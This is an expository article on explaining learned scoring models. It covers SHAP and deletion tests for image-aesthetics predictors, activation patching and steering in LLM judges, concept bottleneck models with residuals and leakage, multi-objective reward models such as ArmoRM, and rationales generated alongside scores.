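Such a ranking depends heavily on the data. "Quality" ranks first in PARA and last in EVA. PARA's raters judged the overall quality of the image, while EVA's raters said how much they liked each attribute, and Soydaner and Wagemans suggest that this difference in wording may explain the difference in rank. They also warn against concluding from AADB that symmetry is unimportant. That conclusion would contradict earlier research in psychology, and AADB's raters marked most pictures as neutral for symmetry, so it had little chance to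 affect the predictions.

The importance of motion blur in AADB also depends on the method used to measure it. Soydaner and Wagemans also fitted a linear regression, which predicts the overall score as a weighted sum of the attributes. Motion blur has the second-largest of the eleven weights there, but it is near the bottom of the SHAP ranking. They prefer the SHAP ranking, partly because the relation between AADB's attributes and its overall scores does not look linear. But the linear regression reaches a rank correlation of 0.940, as good as the 0.939 of the more flexible model, so non-linearity is probably not the main reason the rankings disagree. A weight measures the effect of a one-unit change, while the SHAP ranking reflects how much an attribute contributed to the predicted scores of actual photographs. If most photographs are neutral for motion blur, it can have a large weight and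 still contribute almost nothing. The linear regression's performance also implies that interactions between attributes, which Soydaner and Wagemans plot at length, add little to predictive accuracy.

These results explain a model that takes attribute ratings as input, not a network that takes pixels as input. Such a network may have no internal counterpart to "content", or may give it a different weight. The high correlations do not show that such networks have been explained either, because the same people rated the attributes and gave the overall scores. Someone who likes a picture may well rate its lighting higher for that reason, so the attribute ratings could predict the overall score because they partly repeat it. Kong and colleagues' network, which worked from pixels, reached a correlation of only 0.678 on AADB.

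Lisaius and Wehrwein (*Explaining Automatic Image Assessment*, 2025) look for influential features without asking anyone to label them. They train separate networks on altered versions of AVA that represent features such as depth, blur and saliency (how much each part of a picture stands out), and compare the results. If a network can predict the votes from depth alone, then depth carries information about the votes in that dataset. A network trained on the full photographs might still ignore depth, because it can get the same information from something else.

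Findings of this sort may also not hold for other pictures and raters. *Predicting beauty, liking, and aesthetic quality* (2023) compares twelve collections of rated artworks and photographs. It finds some common patterns, but the collections differ widely in how well measurable image properties predict the ratings.

### Deletion tests

Attribution methods can rank the same features differently, and a deletion test is a common way to compare the methods. A program removes the feature that a method ranks highest, usually by replacing its value with a fixed one, and scores the item again. It then repeats this down the ranking. If the ranking is faithful, the early removals should change the score more than removals in random order would. The test can also start from an empty input and add the top features first, which should quickly bring the score close to the original.

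Removing the evidence for "cat" from a classifier's input should lower the probability of "cat". Sithakoul, Meftah and Feutry (2024), in *BEExAI*, point out that a score has no such expected direction, because removing an important feature may raise or lower it. For example, a photograph might score 6.4 against a reference of 6.2, with contributions of +0.9 from composition, +0.1 from colour and −0.8 from noise. Removing the noise would raise the score to 7.2. Ranking the contributions from most positive to most negative would put noise last, below colour, even though noise has eight times the effect.

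They therefore rank features by the size of their contribution, ignoring its sign, and measure the size of the change in the output. In a table of diamonds with nine features each, keeping the signs made the output change noticeably at the start and end of the deletions but little in between. When the signs were dropped, deleting the top-ranked features had the most effect, as it should.

Even with the signs dropped, effects in opposite directions can cancel. In the example, deleting composition lowers the score from 6.4 to 5.5, and deleting the noise as well raises it to 6.3, only 0.1 from where it began. A test that checked the score only after both deletions would give a correct ranking a low mark. Adding up the size of each change, 0.9 and then 0.8, avoids this.

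Sithakoul and colleagues ran such tests on about fifty tabular datasets. For neural networks, Shapley values estimated by sampling came first on more than 59% of the datasets on each of four measures of faithfulness, and no other method came first on more than 12%. On a fifth measure, called infidelity, plain gradients came first most often, on 45% of the datasets. Which method ranks as most faithful therefore depends on the measure. None of the datasets contained photographs, so the ranking could be different for pixels.

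### Pictures unlike any in the training data

Removing part of an input means replacing it with something else, so a deletion test needs a reference point too. Sithakoul and colleagues use zero but caution that the choice needs more study, especially where it creates inputs unlike the data.

Photographs make this problem worse. A grey square has hard edges and a flat colour, and few training pictures will have contained one. If covering part of the sky with a grey square lowers the score by half a point, the network may be responding to the loss of the sky or to the ugliness of the square. A blurred patch looks more natural, but many quality models learn to penalise blur, so part of the drop in their scores comes from the blur itself. One simple check is to cover something dull, such as a blank wall. If the score falls by half a point there too, the square is probably causing the drop.

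Some researchers respond by retraining the network. In a procedure called ROAR, for "remove and retrain", they delete the most highly ranked pixels from every picture, train a new network on the altered pictures and measure how much accuracy it loses. The new network has been trained on grey patches, so the loss can't be explained by their being unfamiliar. But the new network may rely on different features from the original. Suppose the original relied on sharp foregrounds, which usually come with rich colours. With the foregrounds deleted, the new network can learn to use the colours and lose little accuracy, so a correct attribution would seem wrong. Like the networks that Lisaius and Wehrwein trained, the new network shows what information remains in the altered pictures rather than what the original network used.

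Realistic infilling keeps the original network and uses an image generator to fill the gap with something plausible, such as open water in place of the boat, so that the input still looks like an ordinary photograph. Many fillings are plausible, and the score may depend on which one the generator picks, so it would be sensible to average over several. The generator may also put back what the test was meant to remove. If it replaces a patch of pink sky with more pink sky, the score hardly changes, however much the pink contributes to it. Infilling is therefore better suited to testing objects than qualities that run through the whole picture.

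### Replacing parts of a judge's computation

Researchers can make similar substitutions inside a network, replacing its layers or the numbers that pass between them. In *Beyond Scores*, Vasava and Jiang (2026) did this with two LLM judges that rate summaries of news articles from 1 to 5, Themis (built on Llama-3-8B) and Prometheus (built on Mistral-7B). Each has 32 layers, numbered from 0 to 31. For every word or word fragment in the text, the model keeps a list of numbers that each layer updates. Each layer uses attention, which moves information between positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes the numbers at each position separately. The model computes its rating from the list at the last position.

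Vasava and Jiang had GPT-4o insert a single error into each of many good summaries. Four kinds of error damaged the language, such as a wrong tense or a misspelling, and four damaged the content, such as a wrong name or number. The judge then processed both versions, and the researchers saved its internal numbers, or activations, from the clean one. Next they ran the damaged version again with one activation replaced by its clean counterpart. The effect of the replacement is

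(X_patched − X_corrupt) / (X_clean − X_corrupt)

where X is a measure of the output, such as the average of the five ratings weighted by their probabilities. If the clean summary gets 4.2, the damaged one 3.2 and the patched run 3.7, the effect is 0.5, so the replacement has restored half the lost rating. The method is called activation patching. *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (2026), which applies it to models that answer on a seven-point scale, describes it as a test of whether a swap is sufficient to restore the original behaviour.

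In both judges, replacing the MLP output at the damaged word had an effect in layers 0 to 5 and almost none later. Restoring a word's activations so early comes close to restoring the word itself, so the results at the last position are more informative. In Themis, attention mattered there mainly in layers 13 to 15, and the MLPs mattered after that, most of all in layer 31. Vasava and Jiang infer that attention compares the summary with the article and carries the result to the last position, where the later MLPs turn it into a rating. Prometheus was similar, except that its attention mattered at more depths and its last MLP pushed the rating the opposite way.

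Vasava and Jiang also applied the model's final read-out step to the intermediate values after each layer, a technique called the logit lens. In Themis, the five ratings had almost no probability until about layer 22, and their probability rose most steeply at layer 26. In Prometheus, the steepest rise came at layer 25. The rating may exist earlier in a form that the read-out step can't detect, so they treat the early values as rough. Themis's final rating was 2 for summaries with a wrong name or a reversed meaning, and 4 for those with a wrong tense.

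A further experiment set the output of single attention heads to zero, one of 32 in each layer. In Themis, 30.2% of the heads with a noticeable effect were in layers 10 and 11, nearly five times the share that an even spread would give. Some of these heads lowered the rating and others raised it. The heads with a noticeable effect were less concentrated in Prometheus, with 39.9% in layers 10 to 15, about twice the even share. Later layers don't normally receive all zeros from a head, so the results for single heads deserve more caution than those from patching, which uses activations the model really produced.

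Training Themis as a judge seems to have adjusted mechanisms that already existed in Llama-3-8B, the model from which it was made. When Vasava and Jiang repeated the patching on Llama-3-8B, attention carried information to the last position at about the same depth as in Themis, and the later MLPs had about the same effect (0.131, against 0.125 in Themis). But the earlier MLPs had several times more effect at the last position than they do in Themis, and the rating emerged two layers later, at layer 28.

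Vasava and Jiang conclude that the judges respond to the error itself rather than mapping surface features to a rating. Their evidence supports this for errors that changed the rating, since they kept only pairs in which it changed. It does not show how often a judge misses an error, or why an ordinary summary with no planted error gets a 3. Like a heatmap, the result shows where the information is, but a writer who knows that layers 13 to 15 carry the information about a wrong name still doesn't know what the judge penalizes. Both judges were instructed to output only the number, so the findings may not hold when a judge writes its reasons first.

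### Directions in a judge's hidden state

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, attach a name to part of the computation. They study cues, meaning information that should not affect a score, such as a note that "87% of reviewers found this unhelpful". They feed the judge the same answer with and without the cue and subtract one set of activations from the other. Summarised over many answers, these differences give a direction v for that cue. To test it, they add a multiple of the direction at one layer,

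h′ = h + αv

where h is the layer's original activations and α is the strength, and let the remaining layers run as usual. Adding the direction for a negative cue to the activations for a clean answer made the judge score as if the cue were present. Subtracting it from the activations for an answer with the cue brought the score back to nearly its original level.

Any large enough disturbance might change a score, so Xu and colleagues repeated the test with random directions of the same length. These shifted the scores by at most a tenth as much as the right cue's direction did. Directions from the wrong cue had effects 2 to 2.5 times smaller than the right one and 2.8 to 4.5 times larger than a random one. The cues therefore seem to affect the score partly through a shared mechanism. Directions of this kind also helped predict which answers would lose at least a point. On three sets of questions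 not used to find the directions, the predictor ranked a random affected answer as more likely to lose a point than a random unaffected one about 82% of the time, compared with about 63% for a language model given only the text.

The method is biased towards clear results, because Xu and colleagues estimated the directions from answers whose scores the cue had strongly shifted. The strength they needed also varied, from about 2 for one cue to about 76 for another at a different layer. They claim only that the direction is sufficient to move the score. A real cue might lower the judge's score through a different mechanism, and they name causal tracing, which Vasava and Jiang used on errors in summaries, as one way to test this.

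## Models that compute the score from named concepts

Attribution and activation patching try to explain a model that has already been trained. Another approach is to build a model that adds up its score from named properties, as a teacher adds up marks for each criterion in a rubric. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) proposed a design that most later work builds on. One part of the model estimates a list of concepts from the input, such as the wing colour of a bird in a photograph, and another part predicts the answer from that list alone. If the model wrongly lists "black wings", a person can correct the entry and get a new answer.

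Such a model needs concept labels for its training pictures, which few datasets have. *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou, 2022) avoids this problem by adding concepts to an existing network, using a separate and much smaller set of labelled examples. Liu and Wagemans apply nearly the same method to aesthetic scores.

### From example pictures to a score

Liu and Wagemans start with CLIP-ResNet50, an existing network that turns a photograph x into an embedding f(x), a list of 1,024 numbers. Without changing the network, they add eleven concepts, one for each attribute in AADB. For example, they take the 100 photographs rated highest for light and the 100 rated lowest. A linear classifier finds the flat boundary that best separates the two groups' embeddings. The direction for light is the boundary's normal vector, which is perpendicular to it and points towards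 the highly rated group.

Each photograph then gets a number for each concept,

pᵢ(x) = ⟨f(x), cᵢ⟩ / ‖cᵢ‖²

where cᵢ is the direction for concept i, ‖cᵢ‖ is its length, and the angle brackets mean that one multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. This number, the projection, is larger the further the embedding extends along the direction. The score is a weighted sum of the projections,

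h(x) = b + Σ wᵢpᵢ(x)

with a constant b, called the bias. Liu and Wagemans choose b and the weights to minimise the squared error plus a penalty, λ[α Σ|wᵢ| + (1 − α) Σwᵢ²], which keeps the weights small and can set unhelpful ones to exactly zero.

Eleven concepts will not capture everything that affects people's ratings. Liu and Wagemans therefore freeze h and fit a second predictor to the error that remains,

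g(x) = ⟨w_r, f(x)⟩ + b_r

which has a weight for each of the 1,024 numbers in the embedding. Its output is the residual, the part of the score that the named concepts do not supply. The hybrid model's score is h(x) + g(x). As a baseline, they also fit an ordinary linear regression to the embedding, with no concepts at all. The table gives the rank correlations with human scores.

| Dataset | Concepts only | Hybrid | Regression without concepts |
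|---|---|---|---|
| AADB | 0.697 | 0.745 | 0.740 |
| PARA | 0.803 | 0.877 | 0.872 |
| LAPIS (artworks) | 0.805 | 0.817 | not reported |
| BAID (artworks) | 0.380 | 0.502 | 0.435 |

Eleven numbers per photograph are enough to rank the AADB images almost as well as NIMA, which reaches 0.708. The list of concepts for artworks is different and includes 26 styles and 7 genres from LAPIS. The residual adds little on LAPIS but a lot on BAID, whose scores come from votes in themed online contests. Liu and Wagemans suspect that those votes partly reflect popularity and how well a work fitted the theme.

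On AADB, interesting content has the largest weight, followed by object emphasis and the colour concepts. Liu and Wagemans point out that this order resembles the SHAP ranking for the same dataset. The rankings differ on PARA, where composition has the largest weight in Liu and Wagemans's model and quality only a moderate one, while *Unveiling The Factors of Aesthetic Preferences with Explainable AI* ranked quality first.

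A larger weight need not mean a larger influence on the scores unless the projections are first rescaled to a common spread. Doubling the length of cᵢ leaves its direction unchanged but halves every projection, so the weight has to double to give the same contribution. The size of a weight therefore depends partly on the length of the vector that the classifier produced.

### One photograph, from 0.538 to 0.792

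Liu and Wagemans give the example of a photograph from AADB that people scored 0.800 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. The model's bias is 0.538. The named concepts raise the score to 0.673, and the hybrid model's residual raises it to 0.792, within 0.008 of the human average. The residual therefore contributes 47% of the increase over the bias, and no named concept explains that part.

They report that vivid colour, colour harmony and the rule of thirds are the photograph's most prominent attributes, meaning those with the largest projections. An attribute's contribution to the score is its projection multiplied by its weight. The rule of thirds has only a middling weight on AADB, so it could contribute less than some attribute with a smaller projection.

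The bias is also a poor reference point, because it is the score of an embedding whose projections are all zero, and an average photograph's projections need not be zero. Relative to the average photograph, concept i contributes wᵢ times the difference between its projection and the average projection, so a different concept may contribute the most. The shares of the concepts and the residual change too. The residual should average about zero over the training photographs, because the fit leaves both constants free. Its contribution relative to an average photograph is therefore still 0.119, but the concepts' contribution is no longer 0.135. If the average score were 0.6, for example, the concepts would contribute only 0.073, and the residual would supply 62% of the difference from the average score.

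### Whether the "light" direction measures light

The explanation can mislead if a concept's name doesn't match what its classifier detects. AADB's labels make it easy to confuse a particular quality with general appeal, because a high rating for light means that the light helped the picture. The 100 photographs with the best ratings for light are probably good in other ways too, and the classifier can learn to separate the groups by those differences instead of by light.

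If the two groups differ by 2 units in general appeal and 1 unit in light, with the same amount of random scatter in each, the classifier's direction will lie about 27 degrees from appeal and 63 degrees from light, even though the model lists it as "light".

The problem is probably worse on PARA. Yang and colleagues call the correlation between its quality and aesthetic ratings "extremely high", and they find correlations of around 0.5 among most of the attributes. Ryu and Yanaka (2026), in *What Do Vision-Language Models Encode for Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment?*, relied mainly on AADB because its attributes are less strongly correlated. They fitted linear predictors to the activations of two families of vision-language model, Qwen3-VL and Gemma 3, and measured how well the predictors recovered AADB's ratings. The best rank correlations were 0.727 for the overall score and 0.722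 for object emphasis, but only 0.509 for light, 0.329 for symmetry and 0.288 for the rule of thirds.

These networks differ from CLIP-ResNet50, and part of the shortfall comes from the labels, since raters marked most photographs as neutral for some attributes. Still, if overall appeal is easy to recover from an embedding and the rule of thirds is hard, a classifier trained on photographs that differ in both will tend to learn overall appeal. The rule of thirds was one of the three attributes Liu and Wagemans singled out in their example.

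Concept directions are known to pick up other concepts that are correlated with the intended one in the training examples. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) calls this entanglement and gives the example of a "striped" direction that also encodes red. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) attributes it to fitting each direction separately, so that correlations in the training pictures can give several concepts similar directions. Liu and Wagemans's projection formula also treats each direction separately, so overlapping directions count the same feature more than once. If the directions for vivid colour and colour harmony have length 1 and a cosine of 0.8, an embedding that extends one unit along the vivid colour direction alone scores 1 for vivid colour and 0.8 for harmony.

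A classifier can even miss the right direction when the two groups differ only in the concept. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) proves this for a simple case with two dimensions. The concept lies along the horizontal axis, and an unrelated distraction varies along a line at an angle τ from the vertical. There is also a little random noise with variance σ². Instead of the true direction (1, 0), the classifier tends to prefer (1, w₂), where

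w₂ = −sin τ cos τ / (σ² + cos² τ)

because tilting the direction cancels out some of the distraction. With τ at 45 degrees and σ² at 0.1, w₂ is −0.83 and the direction is about 40 degrees off. It separates the groups better than the true direction would, so high accuracy doesn't rule out the error.

Koh and colleagues similarly argued in 2020 that accurate prediction of a concept is necessary but not sufficient for interpreting a network, since it doesn't show how to change that concept alone. One way to test the aesthetic model would be to choose two groups with the same overall ratings, fit the directions again, and measure how far the directions move. LAPIS is less exposed to the problem because its labels record whether a painting is, for example, a landscape or Pop Art, rather than whether that helped the painting.

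### What the residual can hide

The residual predictor, which Liu and Wagemans describe as a supplement that leaves the interpretable part intact, does not change the concept weights. But it receives the whole embedding, including the directions that the concepts use, so it can add to a concept's effect on the final score or cancel it. If the concept part adds 0.03 for each unit of light and the residual predictor subtracts 0.02 along the same direction, the final score rises by only 0.01 per unit.

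The formulas have a more serious consequence. Each projection is a weighted sum of the numbers in the embedding, so the hybrid score is too:

h(x) + g(x) = ⟨w_r + Σ wᵢcᵢ/‖cᵢ‖², f(x)⟩ + b + b_r

Since w_r can take any value, so can the part in front of the comma. With enough photographs, an exact least-squares fit would therefore give the same final scores as the regression without concepts, even if the concepts were eleven random directions. The choice of concepts would only affect how the model divides up the score. The figures for AADB and PARA are consistent with this, since the hybrid and the plain regression differ by only 0.005 on each. On BAID they differ by 0.067, so at least one of the two fits there can't have been an exact least-squares solution.

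Fitting the concepts first gives them priority in explaining whatever the residual could also explain. But the penalty shrinks the concept weights, and the formula for the residual has no penalty, so the residual can recover some of what the concepts lost. Part of the 0.119 in the example may come from light or colour, and part of the 0.135 may come from general appeal. One remedy would be to give the residual predictor only the part of the embedding at right angles to every concept direction.

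Yuksekgonul and colleagues, who fit their residual in the same way, checked whether it overrode the concepts. In their classification tasks, it changed the prediction only when the concepts had produced the wrong class, though they warn that it may dominate when the concepts are insufficient. When a model predicts a score instead of a class, nearly every prediction from the concepts alone is off by some amount, so the residual corrects the score of nearly every photograph.

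*Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (Debot and Marra, 2025) proposes a measure of how much a classifier depends on such a side route. Debot and Marra replace the residual with something that doesn't depend on the input and count how often the predicted class stays the same. For models trained only for accuracy, it stayed the same at a low rate, even on a task where the concepts contained all the necessary information. Training a model to keep the two predictions close can reduce accuracy very little. When one model was trained this way to predict whether celebrities looked young in photographs, its accuracy went from 84.94% to 84.75%, and its largest weights moved from unnamed inputs to concepts such as grey hair. For a scoring model, the corresponding measure would be the average size of the change in score when the residual is removed.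 In Liu and Wagemans's example, removing it changes the score by 0.119.

Debot and Marra also distinguish a transparent formula from transparent inputs. Liu and Wagemans's hybrid has a transparent formula because it is a simple sum, but one of the terms, the residual, has no meaning that a photographer could use. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) describes the residual as preserving performance while reducing faithfulness to the bottleneck.

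People can still correct concepts by hand when a model has a residual. *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) added a linear residual to post-hoc bottleneck models and found no significant change in how quickly their predictions improved as people supplied the right concept values. This is expected when the score is a sum, because correcting a projection changes h but not g. Retaking the photograph in better light, however, changes the whole embedding, and with it the other ten projections and the residual, so one cannot predict the change in score from the weight for light.

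### One set of weights for every kind of picture

Liu and Wagemans use the same weights for a portrait and a city skyline. In *Scene-Aware Image Aesthetic Quality Assessment*, Daryanavard, Shahbahrami and colleagues (2026) argue that an attribute's importance depends on the scene, and that depth of field, for instance, matters more in photographs of nature than of architecture. They labeled AADB's photographs by scene, using ten categories, and trained a network to use the labels. The network has separate components for people and static scenes, the two categories in which the relation between attributes and scores differed most.

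Without scene information, their network reached a rank correlation of 0.683. Adding the scene label raised it to 0.712, and the full design reached 0.743, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.715 to 0.776. The scene evidently helps predict the score. But the network predicts the score and the eleven attributes side by side rather than computing one from the other, so these results don't show that the attributes' weights vary by scene. The label could help simply because people rate landscapes higher than pictures of other things. Fitting Liu and Wagemans's weighted sum separately for each scene would be a more direct test.

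Some evidence suggests that fixed weights are adequate, at least for AADB's own ratings. A plain linear regression on people's attribute ratings predicts the overall scores as well as more flexible models do. But those people had seen the whole picture when they judged whether the light helped it, so their ratings already took the scene into account. A single direction in an embedding has to capture whether the light helps across all scenes. Soft, dim light may help a portrait and spoil a picture of a building, so a direction that detects dimness would give the wrong lighting rating for one of them.

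### Information that leaks through the concepts

A residual bypasses the concepts openly. Information can also get past them inside the concept values, which researchers call leakage. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, define it by means of mutual information, I(A; B), which measures how much knowing A reduces one's uncertainty about B. Let cᵢ be the true value of a concept, ĉᵢ the model's estimate and y the right answer. The model has concepts-task leakage if

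I(ĉᵢ; y) > I(cᵢ; y)

that is, if the estimate carries more information about the answer than the true concept does. It has interconcept leakage if its estimates carry more information about one another than the true concepts do.

This can happen because the estimates are graded. Values of 0.91 and 0.94 for symmetry both mean "symmetrical", but if training gives 0.94 mainly to pictures with an attractive subject, the second decimal place passes information about the subject to the rest of the model. Parisini and colleagues demonstrate the effect with two yes-or-no concepts and an answer that is "yes" when either concept is present. When training put little emphasis on getting the concepts right, the values for one concept followed the answer more closely than the concept itself. They also describe a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy. The right treatment depends on whether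 the cancer has spread, but spread is not one of the concepts, so the model may encode it in its value for tumour grade. If it does, a doctor who corrects the grade changes the recommendation for reasons unrelated to the grade.

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) relates the problem to two properties of a representation. A representation is sufficient if it keeps all the information about a concept, and minimal if it keeps nothing else. Accurate concept estimates are evidence that a representation is sufficient, but not that it is minimal.

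Liu and Wagemans find their directions before they use any overall scores, so their training does not reward hiding information in the projections. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) notes that leakage can still occur when a model learns the concepts first. The projections vary by degree, and the weights then favour the directions that best predict the score. If the direction for content happens to reflect general appeal more than the others do, it will get a larger weight for that reason.

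Low leakage alone does not show that the concepts explain the answer. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) calculated concepts-task leakage for four designs. An ordinary concept bottleneck scored 0.0523, and two designs with richer representations scored 0.0982 and 0.1084. The fourth scored 0.0017, but only because it predicts the answer from the image rather than from its concepts.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is necessary, because in practice the list of concepts is nearly always incomplete. Most researchers have treated leakage as a defect. Espinosa Zarlenga calls it benign if it supplies the information that the concepts lack and stays separate from the part of the representation that changes when someone corrects a concept. He encourages benign leakage by adding a term to the training loss that penalises wrong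 answers when the model receives the true concept values.

In his main example, a model identifies bird species from 22 concepts and 500 unnamed values. It was right 73.3% of the time, compared with 47.6% for a model without leakage, and it estimated the concepts about equally well. On average, the two models shared 4.31 of the five inputs with the largest weights for each species, while two training runs of the model without leakage shared 4.45. Without the extra term in the loss, the overlap was only 2.01. He concludes that the accurate model uses the concepts in much the same way as the one without leakage, and that a partial explanation of an accurate prediction is better than an equally partial explanation of a poor one.

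This is a good argument for letting models use more than their concepts, and it applies to aesthetic scores, where no one has a complete list of concepts. It is a weaker defense of the explanations, because a model can have five large weights on named concepts and 500 small ones that together matter more. Debot and Marra note that a model may respond well to corrected concepts and still depend heavily on its side route. Whether leakage is harmless depends on what the explanation is for. An expert who wants to correct the model's mistakes may not mind it, but a photographer who asks why her picture got 0.792 needs to know how much of the explanation is missing.

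### Named objectives in reward models

Reward models score chatbot answers, usually so that developers can train a chatbot to give answers with higher scores. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, built one called ArmoRM that computes its score from 19 named objectives, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. For a prompt x and an answer y, the score is

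R(x, y) = Σ gᵢ(x) r′ᵢ(x, y)

where r′ᵢ is the adjusted score for objective i. The weights gᵢ are never negative and add up to 1. A small network calculates them from the prompt, so that safety can count for a lot when the request is dangerous and for little when it is a maths problem.

ArmoRM has no residual, so the 19 contributions add up to the whole score. Two answers to the same prompt get the same weights, so the difference between their scores is the sum of each weight times the difference on that objective. The other answer is the reference point, and there is no bias to interpret. On RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model prefers the better of two answers, ArmoRM scored 89.0. A conventional reward model of the same size scored 83.6, and GPT-4 Turbo, used as an LLM judge, scored 84.2. ArmoRM had additional training data, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from the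 named objectives.

The names raise the same doubt as the names of aesthetic concepts. Each objective is a linear function of activations in a network that had already learned to predict which answers people prefer, so "honesty" may partly measure general preference. Most of the objectives also rose with length. Wang, Xiong and their co-authors therefore subtract a multiple of the verbosity score from each,

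r′ᵢ = rᵢ − λᵢ r_verbosity

and choose λᵢ so that the result has no rank correlation with verbosity on one large dataset. On other answers a correlation may remain. The adjusted objective is also no longer quite what its name suggests, since a long answer now needs more honesty than a short one to get the same honesty score.

When the weights vary with the prompt, part of the explanation for a score lies in the network that sets them. That network has three hidden layers of 1,024 units, and it outputs the weights without an explanation of them. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for analysing reward models, does not summarise ArmoRM's varying weights as one direction, because the direction changes with the prompt. For overall analyses it uses the plain average of the 19 objectives' directions, which it describes as an approximation.

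*Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) trains chatbots on mixtures of ArmoRM's objectives, such as honesty and safety, and then checks the chatbots' scores on objectives that were not in the mixture. Other researchers have replaced the fixed list of objectives with components, called experts, that a model learns from ordinary preference data. People or language models name the experts afterwards, for example by looking at the prompts for which an expert has the most weight.

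Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Routing Weights*, object that an expert's weight shows where it is used but not what it prefers. An expert with a weight of 0.8 that scores two answers equally has no effect on the choice between them, whereas one with a weight of 0.2 whose scores differ by 3 changes the gap between the answers' overall scores by 0.6. For each expert, they therefore select the pairs of answers for which the weight times the size of the difference is largest, and have a language model describe what the top ten have in common. They also train the model so that its preference in each pair depends on few experts. On a dataset from Reddit, the expert and the full model preferred the same answer in 92.9% of the selected pairs, compared with 61.6% for an earlier model whose experts were named from the weights alone. Accuracy fell from 70.4% to 68.6%.

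The descriptions fit only moderately well. When a language model judged whether new pairs matched an expert's description, its judgements had a rank correlation of 0.42 with the expert's contributions on the Reddit data and 0.36 on a second dataset. Removing an expert reversed the model's choice in only 7.2% of the Reddit pairs on which that expert had the most influence, so the other experts usually produced the same preference without it.

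## Written reasons produced alongside a score

A model that computes its score from named concepts can only give reasons from its list. Written reasons that accompany a score, which researchers call a rationale, can also cover a branch at the edge of the frame, a visual joke or the way a shadow leads the eye, and a photographer can read them without knowing what a projection is. A weighted sum shows how many points each concept adds, but a rationale usually doesn't show how much each reason changed the score, and a branch it mentions may have had no effect.

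Suppose a photographer reads, "The colours work well together, but the horizon tilts. 5.9." The model may have computed the sentence and the score separately from the same internal features. It may have output 5.9 first and then a sentence to go with it, which the software moved to the front. Or it may have written the sentence and then the number. The photographer sees the same text in each case, but what she can conclude about whether the tilted horizon lowered her score depends on how the model produced it.

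### Text and score from shared features

In the loosest of these connections, a network computes features of the picture, and two separate parts of the network turn them into a score and a text:

picture → features → score

picture → features → text

An arrow means that changing what is on its left can change what is on its right. No arrow connects the text and the score, so replacing the text with its opposite would not change the score. One can infer only that the text and the score may reflect some of the same properties of the picture.

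The Neural Aesthetic Image Reviewer (2018) is an early model of this kind. Wang and colleagues trained and tested it on 52,118 photographs from AVA and 312,708 comments by users of DPChallenge, six for each photograph. They labelled a photograph "high" if its average vote was at least 5.5 and "low" if it was below 4.5, and they left out the rest. The model therefore outputs a class and not a score, but its design would work for either. An existing image network turns the picture into 2,048 numbers. In the best version, three small layers process these numbers: one for the classifier, one for the comment writer and one that both use. Training minimises

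L = α L_class + β L_text

where L_class penalises wrong classes, L_text penalises the model for giving a low probability to the words that people wrote, and α and β set the balance.

Neither term compares the class with the comment. If a photograph with low votes received a kind comment, training pushes the model to output both. The best version trained on both tasks classified 76.46% of the test photographs correctly, compared with 72.96% for a classifier trained alone, so comments and votes seem to depend on some of the same properties. But this overall improvement doesn't show that a remark about soft focus identifies what led the model to put a particular photograph in the low class.

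Comments from photography websites are a poor source of reasons for a score. Zhong, Zhou and Qiu (2023), in *Aesthetically Relevant Image Captioning*, collected 510,000 photographs and more than five million comments from DPChallenge. They observed that most comments discuss the objects in a picture rather than its aesthetic qualities. A model that imitates all the comments equally will therefore often describe what a photograph shows instead of assessing qualities such as its lighting.

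To remedy this, they rate every sentence for aesthetic relevance. The rating is the sum of five components, which depend on aesthetic words such as "composition" and "contrast" (from a list of 1,022), object words such as "tree" and "dog" (from a list of 2,146), the sentence's length, its sentiment, and how distinctive its words are. During training, they multiply the penalty for each sentence by its relevance, so the model learns mostly from the relevant ones. When the trained model describes a new picture, it generates many candidate sentences. A program groups similar candidates, discards the groups whose average relevance is below that of the training data, and keeps the most relevant sentence from each remaining group.

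Zhong and colleagues report that sentences with higher relevance predict a photograph's rating more accurately. This suggests that the relevance measure is meaningful, but sentiment is one of its components, and "I love this" may predict a high rating without giving a reason for it. The program also selects sentences that sound like criticism without using a model that scores the picture, so the selection makes the text more plausible but not more faithful.

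### Separate losses for words and numbers

A multimodal language model can write its score and its comment in a single stream of text. In *Regression Over Classification*, Ma, He and colleagues (2026) regard some of the resulting connection between score and comment as a source of error. Standard training treats each digit of a written score as simply right or wrong, so if the correct first digit is 7, a 6 can be penalized as much as a 0.

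Rating words cause a different problem if a second loss compares the numerical score with the human average, because the two losses can pull the same probabilities in different directions. For example, a photograph with a human average of 3.6 on a scale from 1 to 5 falls within the range for "good". The loss on the text pushes the probability of "good" towards 1, which would make the score 4.0. The loss on the score is lowest when the weighted average is 3.6, as it is with probabilities of 0.6 on "good" and 0.4 on "fair".

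Ma and his co-authors avoid the conflict with a method called ROC4MLLM. They add ten score tokens to the model's vocabulary, along with a marker that shows where a score goes. When the model outputs the marker, a program replaces it with the average of the ten scores, weighted by the probabilities the model gives their tokens. Training uses one loss for the words and the marker and another for the number. They trained three models this way, each with and without comments. The table gives the rank correlations with human scores.

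| Model | Standard, score only | Standard, score and comment | ROC4MLLM, score only | ROC4MLLM, score and comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 0.761 | 0.758 | 0.831 | 0.835 |
| LLaVA 1.5 | 0.775 | 0.767 | 0.793 | 0.794 |
| Qwen2-VL | 0.784 | 0.780 | 0.831 | 0.831 |

Learning to comment slightly lowered the accuracy of all three standard models, and ROC4MLLM eliminated that drop. Differences of 0.003 or 0.004 could easily be due to chance. The gain from the new way of computing the score is much larger and appears even without comments.

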